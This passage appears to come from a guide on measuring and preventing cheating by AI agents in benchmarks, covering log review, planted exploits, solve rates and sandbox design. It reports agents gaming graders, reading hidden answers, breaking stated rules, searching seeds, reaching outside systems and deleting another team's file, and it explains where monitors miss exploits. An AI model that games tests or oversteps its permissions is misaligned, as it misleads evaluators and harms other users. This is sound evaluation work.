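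Like BenchJack's near-perfect scores, these figures don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from exploits. The list of exploitable tasks is mainly useful for deciding which logs to read first.

### Reviewing the logs

Most laboratories have too many logs for people to read, so they use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that gives each log to several reviewer models, along with the original grade, the intended solution and a benchmark-specific rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. For any cheating it finds, each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool averages the reviewers' scores, and CAISI published the detections that averaged at least 5.

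Averaging stops one reviewer's false alarm from counting, but it can also discard a real exploit that only one reviewer noticed. If one of three reviewers is completely certain and the other two find nothing and count as zero, the average is only 3.3 out of 10. Evaluators who use such a panel should have a person look at these disagreements.

The monitor in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* labels individual actions as well as whole runs. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it misses. That test can't cover kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. People also read the logs behind AISI's published capability results.

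Asking the agent is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also poor evidence. Models often didn't discuss the cheating action at all, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit justification in 72% of exploit episodes, though on different tasks and mostly with older models. Searching the reasoning will therefore find some exploits but may miss others.

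Long logs cause further errors. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and noticed that it missed cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, while their average log had about 111. They added a simple program that searches for suspicious text, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web query or a command that looks for flag files. The program also flags legitimate work, because an agent may need to send such a command to the server it is attacking. The judge therefore reviewed every case where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

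Reviewers can also search a whole collection of logs together, which makes it easier to notice, for example, that several models opened the same walkthrough. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Meerkat study, published in April 2026, searched logs from several benchmarks and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). The agents had looked up public walkthroughs or overwritten tests. This count excludes agents that looked for a walkthrough and still failed, because the study covered only successful runs.

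### Testing with planted exploits

The number of exploits a reviewer misses is hard to measure because nobody knows how many an ordinary set of logs contains. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by planting exploits in the sandbox and automatically recording when an agent uses one. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder called `admin`, where the agent could find them, and installed a program that logs every access to those files.

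They then tested five models with increasingly specific instructions. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
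| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a builder can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole nobody has found yet. In that column, every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of its runs.

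The access log reliably shows whether an agent opened a file, but opening a file doesn't always mean the agent passed by exploit. In a run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. The figures for runs without an instruction therefore include agents that broke no stated rule. In another run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but argued that it could still run the scripts inside.

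The log also misses any exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so the true rate of cheating may be higher. The rates depend on the answers being in plain sight. They measure how often an agent takes an easy opportunity, not the share of an existing score that comes from exploits.

Thaman's benchmark places opportunities for exploits within more ordinary tasks. In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two steps. Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so this run counted as both correct and an exploit. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent solved the task without an exploit.

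Fixed rules detect the exploits in this benchmark. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But with a sample of that size, around 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits. The average exploit rate was only about 6.5% before Thaman made the sandbox stricter, so there could be almost as many missed exploits as detected ones. If exploits are rare, an evaluator who checks a detector this way should read many more unflagged logs than flagged ones.

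Evaluators can also use planted exploits to test a log reviewer. They give the reviewer the logs without the record of file accesses and count how many of the accesses the reviewer finds. A reviewer will probably do better on this test than on real exploits, because an agent opening a folder of answers is easier to spot than one making a small change to a test program.

Reading only part of each log saves time but risks missing exploits. In Roth and colleagues' runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, perhaps because the folder was visible from the start. But in BenchShield's hand-labelled runs, the first attempts tended to come much later.

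### The solve rate

After reviewing the logs, the evaluator can calculate the solve rate:

solve rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes by exploit)

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and uses an exploit in 15 of those 60. Exploits account for 25% of its passes, so its solve rate excluding those passes is 60% × 0.75 = 45%.

In a larger study published in July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models web search tools and 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty, and ran each model once on each puzzle. When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. The review found cheating in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. That leaves 132 clean passes, for a solve rate of 26.1%.

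The formula uses the share of passes that come from exploits, which is easy to confuse with the share of runs that include a cheating attempt. The models tried to cheat in 167 runs (33.0% of the total) but failed the task in 89 of them. Those 89 runs don't inflate the score, though they matter for judging how far to trust the models.

A model's pass rate can be much higher than its solve rate. GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles but only 2 cleanly, so its pass rate was five times its solve rate. GPT-5.5 passed 19 puzzles, 15 of them cleanly, so its ratio was only 1.3.

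A solve rate also depends on what the reviewer counts as a pass by exploit. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded every pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, and they counted any web search that named the puzzle or its competition as an attempt. Some of those searches may have found nothing useful. CAISI's reviewers can add a separate label when cheating led directly to the solution, and that label is better for calculating a solve rate. Counting every attempt is more useful for measuring how often an agent breaks the rules.

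#### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without reading the flag from the sandbox's own files or searching the internet for it. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions in detail and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The agents kept their web tools throughout.

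| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Share of passes with cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The models solved more puzzles honestly with the severe prompt than without an instruction, but their pass rate was about five points lower, so the pass rate alone would be misleading. The figures for the standard prompt exclude Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without trying, but this hardly affects the comparison. Without that model, the original solve rate would have been 26.9%.

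Even with the severe prompt, eight models had at least one cheated pass, and in seven runs across all models the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched the sandbox for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the sandbox this way only after receiving the severe prompt. An evaluator who blocks one way of cheating should therefore check the new logs for others.

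The study ran each model only once on each puzzle with each prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four puzzles. In a blog post summarising the study, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions had increased cheating in four models, but the paper finds no reliable evidence of this.

### Why the solve rate can understate ability

The solve rate counts every pass gained through an exploit as a failure, although the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Results for individual models show how large this error can be.

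| Model | Passes without an instruction (of 23) | Clean passes without an instruction | Clean passes with the standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 12 | 7 | 6 |

In its first run, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 35% of the puzzles (8 of 23) without cheating, but it solved 87% cleanly when told not to cheat. Its original pass rate of 83% was much closer to what it could do, even though more than half of those passes involved cheating. Counting only the clean solves from the first run would also have placed it far behind GPT-5.5, which wasn't better with the standard prompt.

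Qwen 3.6 Max shows the opposite pattern. It had five cheated passes, and its clean passes did not rise when it received the instruction, so it may have needed the walkthroughs. The differences for this model are small enough to be due to chance.

Without an instruction, the pass rate across all models was 15 points higher than the solve rate. The standard prompt raised the solve rate by 10 points, so about two thirds of the cheating had probably replaced honest solutions. This roughly agrees with Cursor's reruns, in which Opus 4.8 solved most of the coding tasks again after losing access to the fixes. In both cases, the model may have recalled some of these solutions from training.

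Evaluators can treat the solve rate and pass rate from the same runs as a rough range for the model's ability. The solve rate is the lower figure and assumes that the model would have failed every task it passed by exploit, while the pass rate assumes that it would have solved them all. The model's ability could still fall outside this range, because an agent that fails after spending half its time on web searches might have succeeded without them. A stricter rerun narrows the range by showing how many of the affected tasks the model can solve without exploits.

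The rerun should change as little else as possible, because even an instruction can have side effects. Opus 4.8 had no cheated passes with either prompt, but it had 20 clean passes with the standard prompt and only 14 with the severe one. The severe prompt's long list of forbidden actions may have discouraged legitimate attacks, though with 22 models in the study, one drop of this size could also be chance. In Thaman's benchmark, by contrast, changes to the sandbox removed 87.7% of exploits without lowering the rate of correct results.

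### How the scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

In June 2026, the choice of scoring rule changed one prominent result so much that the evaluators did not trust any version of it. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

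METR (2026) reports three results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under that rule. It would have been far ahead of anything METR could measure reliably under the most generous rule.

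The results differ so much because they depend on a small number of long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Counting the five cheated attempts as failures gives a success rate of 20%, leaving them out gives 40% (2 of 5), and counting them as successes gives 70%. Under the first two rules, the model's time horizon is probably below 16 hours, and under the third it is above.

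Leaving out the runs with cheating introduces its own bias. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds difficult, this rule removes its hardest tasks and makes it look more capable. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

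METR describes one exploit in which the agent's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Withholding hidden test results until the agent finishes, as suggested earlier, may not be enough, because the submitted code can also look for information while it runs. On another task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

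METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), later reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

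### Current rates of cheating

The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

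| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come from a single scenario or from occasional cheating in many.

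Gray Swan's definition is also broader than passing by exploit. In Faisal's example, somebody asks an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. This frees the space but goes beyond what the agent was allowed to do. An evaluator can't use a rate based on this definition in the solve-rate formula, because it includes misconduct that doesn't produce a false pass and may include failed runs.

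### Why rates from different suites cannot be compared

Even on a single benchmark, Cybench, the published rates range from below 1% to more than a third, as the first four rows of this table show.

| Study | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | confirmed successes through cheating | all runs | about 0.3% |
| Meerkat | passes by published solution or altered test | passes | 3.4% |
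| Kouremetis and colleagues | passes with any attempt to cheat | passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | any attempt, successful or not | all runs | 33.0% |
| AISI, its own hacking tasks | any attempt, successful or not | all runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Roth and colleagues, general warning | opening a planted file | completed runs | 11.8–59.8% |
| Thaman | breaking one of the benchmark's fixed rules | all runs | 0–13.9% |

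The 0.3% and 33.0% rates aren't directly comparable as measures of how likely models are to cheat, because Kouremetis and colleagues tested different models, gave them search tools with no instruction against using them, and counted a search for a walkthrough even if the agent never opened one. The last two columns also matter, because an evaluator who divided the 78 cheated passes by all 506 runs would get 15.4% from the same data that gives 37.1%.

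The rate also depends on the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding of reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but over 30% on its research-engineering tasks. Broken tasks can also raise the rate. When AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible, the agent kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. A benchmark with many impossible tasks would make any model look more dishonest than a benchmark whose tasks can be solved honestly.

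Roth and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether different suites measure the same thing. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other suites. On ImpossibleBench, where tests contradict the task description, the four models cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in programming, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench. Because the models' order changes between suites, no conversion factor could correct for the differences.

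GPT-5.6 Sol's rank also changes from test to test. It cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, but less than three of the other four models when Roth and colleagues gave the general warning. In AISI's tests, Sol tried to cheat in 60 of 475 runs, compared with 67 for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). That difference is small enough to be chance, so the results don't show which of the two models cheats more.

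A buyer who wants to compare two models therefore needs rates from the same tasks, harness, prompt and detector, with enough runs to rule out chance. The rates in Gray Swan's table meet most of these conditions, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, these rates apply only to the kinds of temptation in those 25 scenarios. To find out how much of a coding benchmark's score comes from exploits, an evaluator has to review that benchmark's logs.

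## Choosing how realistic to make a sandbox

Closing an exploit that inflates scores can make a sandbox less realistic, so its builder has to decide how much realism to give up. Removing access to the web and the repository's history stops an agent from copying a published fix, but it also takes away resources that developers use every day. Restoring them makes the test more like real work but lets the agent copy the fix again.

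Some exploits can be prevented without making the sandbox less realistic, for example by deleting later commits. This is harder when the exploit depends on something that real work also involves, such as the web. Shao and colleagues trace the problem through the history of benchmarks, from fixed sets of questions to containers and live services. Each step gave agents more to see and change, and so more ways to score without the intended skill.

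*GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of 72 video game programming tasks, tested five combinations of model and harness on its tasks from public projects, once with the network closed and once with it open. Four of the five retrieved the project's original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open. Documentation may have contributed to the gains, but the paper reports direct copying in the logs examined.

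### Four designs for a bug-fixing benchmark

The table compares the four main designs for a benchmark of bug fixes. It leaves out attacks on the grader, which all four allow unless the builder prevents them separately.

| Design | Exploits left open | Legitimate behaviour lost | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Copying the original fix, a newer release or a published copy of the benchmark | None | Little set-up, but somebody must review the logs for lookups | Poor, because pages and search results change |
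| Fully offline | Recalling the fix from training, or finding it in leftover files | Reading online documentation, consulting related projects, installing packages | Installing everything in advance | Good |
| Allow-list of package sites | The same as offline, plus newer releases unless the registry stops at the task's date | Reading online documentation and discussions | A network filter and a list to maintain | Good with a frozen registry |
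| Unpublished repositories | Few at first, more if the tasks leak | None, if the web stays open | Highest, because experts must write or collect the tasks | Good for the owner, but outsiders can't repeat the test |

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but in hacking evaluations it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites. It chose these rules after reviewing how agents had used the internet. Apart from package installations, it saw legitimate uses mostly on hacking tasks, such as looking up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorisations that helps with some cryptography puzzles. Going fully offline would therefore block more legitimate work in hacking evaluations than in coding evaluations.

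CAISI plans to keep checking which sites agents try to reach, which is an easy way to test any restriction. The restriction is working if most blocked requests are for the original pull request, but if most are for documentation, the list of allowed sites is too short.

Evaluators should also publish their network policy. CAISI had to read other evaluators' posted logs to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers document the intended policy.

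A fully offline sandbox is the best default for tasks based on bugs from public projects. An allow-list is worth maintaining when the task includes choosing and installing packages, as in upgrading a project's libraries. Open web access makes sense only if the score is meant to reflect an agent's ability to find existing fixes.

Offline containers need a lot of storage, because each has to hold everything its task requires. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that the containers for SWE-bench Verified take up 605 GB. Isolating the tasks without containers reduced this to 89 GB and cut the average preparation time to about a quarter of what it had been.

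### Private and refreshed tasks

Jain prefers benchmarks built from private repositories because agents can then use the web, as they would in deployment, without finding the fixes online. OpenAI says having experts write tasks privately is "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the freelance network Toptal, illustrates the work involved. It has 100 coding tasks in 87 open-source projects. For each task, an engineer who knew the project requested a change that nobody had published, then wrote the solution. The engineers could use AI to set up the environment but not to invent the task or solve it. The grader had to give the solution full marks and give nothing to the untouched repository or to a change that only added a comment. For 30 tasks, it also had to reject deliberate cheats, such as edited tests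 or special cases for the graded inputs. A senior engineer then checked every task. Of the 39 engineers who contributed, only 17 have tasks in the final set.

Running the benchmark also takes a lot of container time. Claude Opus 5.5 used a container for a median of 80 minutes per attempt, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks take roughly 670 hours for one model.

These tasks still run offline, with the necessary packages already installed. Agents therefore can't look up published fixes, but the tasks don't show how an agent would work with web access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) keeps the web open and makes the answers private instead. Agents receive a real project and the ID of a known vulnerability in one of its dependencies, and must decide whether the vulnerability affects the project. They can look up the vulnerability, as a security analyst would, but security experts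 worked out the answers for the benchmark, so the answers weren't online.

Labelling took about 30 minutes per case, or about 38 hours for the 75 cases before review, which is little work for a test that allows web search. An agent could still guess, since "not affected" is the right answer in 70.7% of cases, so Shi and colleagues also ask for the specific reason, which is harder to guess. Their data is on GitHub, so anyone who repeats the test should check whether the labels are there and block the page if they are.

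#### The objection that outsiders cannot check

Readers have to trust the owner of a private benchmark. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) raises this objection to CursorBench. Nobody outside Cursor can inspect the tasks, rule out a bias towards Cursor's agent, or confirm that the results apply to other companies' work.

The objection is serious. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tests and reference answers of all 731 public tasks. People might trust a private benchmark with as many faults for years.

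Tencent instead publishes everything, including the tests and reference answers. Its team rewrites each task as a short, informal request from a colleague to stop agents from finding the original discussion through a web search. Of the 80 coding tasks, 46 have no original code online. But an agent with web access could still find the published reference answers, so this design is better suited to offline runs. The team also plans to release new versions over time, though a model may learn the answers in training before the next version appears.

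As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. Vrdoljak and colleagues do this with 24 public and 76 private tasks. An outsider can inspect the 24 for bad tests and bias, but cannot confirm that the other 76 are similar.

The split can also reveal a leak, because a model that has seen the public answers should do unusually well on the public part. With only 100 tasks, though, a leak would have to be large to be visible. The margin of error for Opus 5.5's overall score is 4.7 points, and if the scores vary as much within each part, the margin for the difference between the two parts is about 11 points. Evaluators can narrow this margin by comparing the difference with the same difference for older models, which took the test before the public tasks appeared.

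Private answers can become public. Some of Toptal's tasks come from long-standing open issues, and the project's developers may eventually publish a solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues watch the projects for such changes, and plan to add new tasks and retire old public ones. Any private benchmark needs a similar plan, and anyone publishing a score should state which version of the tasks they used.

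### Four designs for web and tool-use tests

Web and tool-use tests involve the same choice, but here the real setting keeps changing.

| Design | Exploits left open | Legitimate behaviour lost | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live sites | Search-engine shortcuts and published answers | None on the included sites, but builders often exclude sites that block bots | Model calls, plus constant upkeep of tasks | Poor |
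| Self-hosted copies | Reading stored answers or reaching the grader, if the network allows it | Handling pop-ups, logins and changing content | Servers and storage, plus building each copy | Good after a reset |
| Recorded traffic | Making the expected calls without helping the user | Any route that the recording doesn't contain | Cheap to rerun, but somebody must make and renew the recordings | Very good |
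| Mocked APIs | Requests that the real service would refuse, and doing nothing | Handling faults, delays and unusual replies | Programming each service | Very good, unless a model plays the customer |

#### What a run costs

When an evaluation uses live sites, the model is the main expense. The ten highest-scoring runs of Online-Mind2Web on *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost between $171 and $1,610 in 2025, or about $0.57 to $5.37 for each of the 300 tasks. The cheapest of these runs had the highest score. These prices are for older models and don't include paying the people who keep the tasks up to date.

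Self-hosted copies add server costs. *Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own experience, ran five WebArena sites on eight cloud machines. The machines cost about $1.54 an hour together, and their storage about $640 a month. A laboratory that ran tests for 50 hours a month would pay $77 for the machines, so nearly 90% of its hosting bill would be storage. Deleting the copies between tests would save most of that money, but the laboratory would have to set them up again each time.

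Copies are also slow to reset. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), starting one of WebArena's shopping sites takes several gigabytes and tens of seconds. *WEBSERV* reduced the start to less than a second by storing only the parts of a site that change. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) shows that such savings depend on the site. It cut the memory for WebArena's code-hosting site by a factor of 51 and the storage by a factor of 6, but made duplicating the shopping site only 1.25 times faster. Builders should therefore measure the savings on their own sites before planning thousands of runs.

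#### How fast live tasks go stale

Live tests lose accuracy within weeks. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks each claim in an agent's answer against the current version of the page that the agent cites. When the benchmark scored the same saved results for 77 tasks three times, the average fell from 69.0% at first to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. The agents' answers hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from changes on the web.

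An evaluator who judged one agent in March and another in April could mistake such a drop for a difference in ability. Judging all agents at the same time avoids this, and the ranking on *EverydayBench* stayed largely stable despite the lower scores. The runs should also be close together in time. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that results depend on when the agent runs and on its geographic location.

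The tasks expire more slowly than the answers. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the older benchmark Mind2Web had expired within a year. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of tasks were invalid or outdated, which *WebForge* dates to about two years after release. The samples differ, but together they suggest that between 36 and 70 tasks in a benchmark of 300 live tasks would have to be replaced each year.

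Some builders choose tasks that go out of date slowly. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests how well agents organise what they find online, avoids tasks that depend on a date or a single website. Its graders still rely on 23 web addresses and on data from websites for 20 tasks. The builders have promised to check these by hand regularly, record every change as a new version and archive the old ones. This work is manageable, but the choice of tasks excludes ones such as finding today's cheapest flight, which many people would want an agent to do.

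#### Recordings of real services

Recording a service's replies and playing them back keeps real data in the test without letting it change. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 121 live services that agents can call through a common interface. They later repeated a sample of the recorded calls. Of the 938 calls that went through, only 33% had the same effect as before, and almost all the others returned a different result. A test using the live services wouldn't have crashed, so its builders might not have noticed that they were grading agents against old answers.

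Developer tools reproduced 90% of their recorded results, while scholarly and government sources that rank search results reproduced only 19 to 25%. So a builder may be able to leave developer tools live and use recordings for search.

A recording contains responses only to the calls made when it was created. An agent that makes a call with no match in the recording gets an error, so an original but valid approach fails. When people reviewed one model's results, they agreed with the grader in 74% of all cases and in about 95% of the cases the grader had passed. The grader's mistakes therefore mostly lowered the score and rarely gave undeserved passes.

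The design leaves one exploit open because the grader checks the agent's calls and their results but not its final answer. An agent could look up the right price, tell the user a wrong one and still pass. In deployment, the user would receive only the wrong price. A builder could close this gap by also checking whether the answer matches the recorded result.

Recordings work best for short tasks because the agent has fewer reasonable routes, so the recording is more likely to contain the one it takes. *WARC-Bench* (2025), for example, stores websites in archive files and tests agents on tasks such as typing text into a spreadsheet cell or choosing a date.

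#### Mixed designs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses its own copies of the sites that hold information for the task and leaves the rest of the web open for searching. This keeps the information the grader needs the same and still lets the agent look up how to use a program. But the agent may also find a published copy of the benchmark, so the builders have to check the logs for this.

Yuan and colleagues instead have language models generate complete websites, including pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow loading. Another agent then checks each task by replaying its known solution in a browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. The process needs no human labour, and each site runs from ordinary files without a server.

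A site without a server has to store its answers in the files the browser loads. On some tasks, the page calculates a code that proves the agent has finished. Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and obscure the program, but the agent's browser must still be able to run it, so an agent that could inspect the page might work out the code without doing the task. On a real shopping site, this calculation would happen on the company's server. A sandbox builder can do the same with a small server, though this makes the set-up slightly more complicated.

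Openness also creates a safety risk. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached systems outside the test, so a builder who chooses live sites should block every destination and action the task doesn't need.

### Randomisation as a cheap middle way

Some exploits depend on details that have no counterpart in reality, such as a fixed order of records or a folder name that appears in every task. A builder can vary these details between runs so that an agent can't rely on them, which is often less work than making them realistic.

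Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, developed this idea for robot simulators in the 1990s. He separated the simulator features that matched something in the real world from the by-products of how he had built the simulator, and varied the by-products at random. A robot controller that relied on a by-product would fail when that by-product changed, so the selection process favoured controllers that used the features matching the real world.

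Shao and colleagues probed one such by-product in a task that involved working out from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Treating only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Real data don't arrive in causal order, so this shortcut exists only in the sandbox. Shuffling the variables before each run removes it and takes one line of code.

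Randomisation also helps against published answers. In the WebArena task about the customer with the most cancelled orders, a builder could reassign the orders among customers for each test and calculate the new answer from the database. Agents that had memorised the old name would then fail, without any effect on those that counted the orders. Running both versions gives a quick estimate of how much memorisation raises scores. If an agent passes 70% of the tasks with the original data and 55% with new data of the same difficulty, about 15 points of its score depended on the old data.

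Random changes needn't make a test harder to repeat. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generating the changes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence of choices. Two laboratories that use the same seed get the same file names, page layouts and network delays.

The agent must not learn the seed, though. In another of Shao and colleagues' cases, the agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It tried about 200,000 seeds to find one that reproduced the first round, then picked the best option every time. Evaluators should draw the seed from a range too large to search, keep it outside the sandbox and publish it only after the test.

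Builders of coding tests can vary the situations in which the grader runs the agent's program. In *GameLogicBench*, agents see one example scenario, and the grader then runs their programs in several others. When its builders graded 36 tasks on the example alone, 418 of the 488 solutions that failed the normal grading passed, and the average solve rate rose by 58 percentage points. Many of these solutions were probably honest attempts that worked only in the simplest case. Hidden scenarios catch both these attempts and programs deliberately written to pass only the example, and players would run into the faults of both.

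Robotics researchers later used random variation more broadly, to prepare robots for conditions that a simulator can't predict exactly. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this approach, called domain randomisation, to agents that use tools by adding noisy text, temporary service errors and irrelevant tools. These additions make a sandbox more like real work but don't necessarily close any exploit, whereas shuffling an artificial order closes an exploit without adding realism. A builder should know whether a particular change is meant to add realism or to close an exploit.

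Randomisation doesn't stop an agent from downloading a fix or forging a test report. It can also break tasks, because the grader needs a correct answer for every variant. Builders should run the reference solution on each variant before using it.

### Which flaws to repair first

Few builders can repair every flaw at once, so it is best to start with the one that adds the most to the score per day or dollar of repair work. The figures in this table are for an imaginary benchmark of 200 tasks.

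| Flaw | Points it adds to the score | Days to repair | Points removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can find the original fixes online | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| An empty answer passes six tasks | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agents exploit weak tests in four tasks | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The agent could forge the test report | 0 so far | 10 | 0 |

The builder should close the network first, then fix the tasks that accept an empty answer. The builder should base scores on a stricter rerun rather than on the number of suspicious logs. A rule in the prompt can serve as a stopgap, though some agents will break it.

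The number of flaws is also a poor guide to how urgently they need fixing. *GameLogicBench* tested its original grader on 666 deliberately faulty solutions to 36 tasks, and the grader accepted 127 of them, which exposed 24 missing checks. Adding those checks and regrading nine models changed only three results. The repair was still worthwhile, because the checks will matter more if later models exploit the gaps, but it was less urgent than the hidden scenarios.

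The flaw in the last row of the table needs separate judgement because no agent has forged a report yet, but one that did could pass all 200 tasks. Shao and colleagues likewise separate how often a flaw occurs from how much damage it does. This flaw should move up the list if a company will use the score to decide whether a model is safe to release, or if a developer will train models in the sandbox. The builder can start with a separate grading container and postpone a full conversion to a system like SplitBench, at about $10 a task.

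After each repair, the builder should measure the remaining flaws again, since one that added nothing before may now add several points.

### When to report a flaw instead of repairing it

It is better to leave a flaw in place, describe it clearly and estimate its effect when fixing it would remove something the score is supposed to measure. For example, a benchmark of research skills needs web access even if some answers are online, but its builders can report the score with and without the affected questions. The same applies when real projects share the flaw, such as tests that the agent can see.

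A small flaw may not be worth fixing if the fix makes new scores incomparable with old ones. If the flaw adds half a point to a score, running the evaluation on a different machine could change the score more. The builder can document the flaw now and fix it in the next version, together with other changes that require new runs.

Other flaws can't be fixed. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably seen the public code of the projects they use during training, although the requested changes are new. Readers of the score need to know about this probable exposure.

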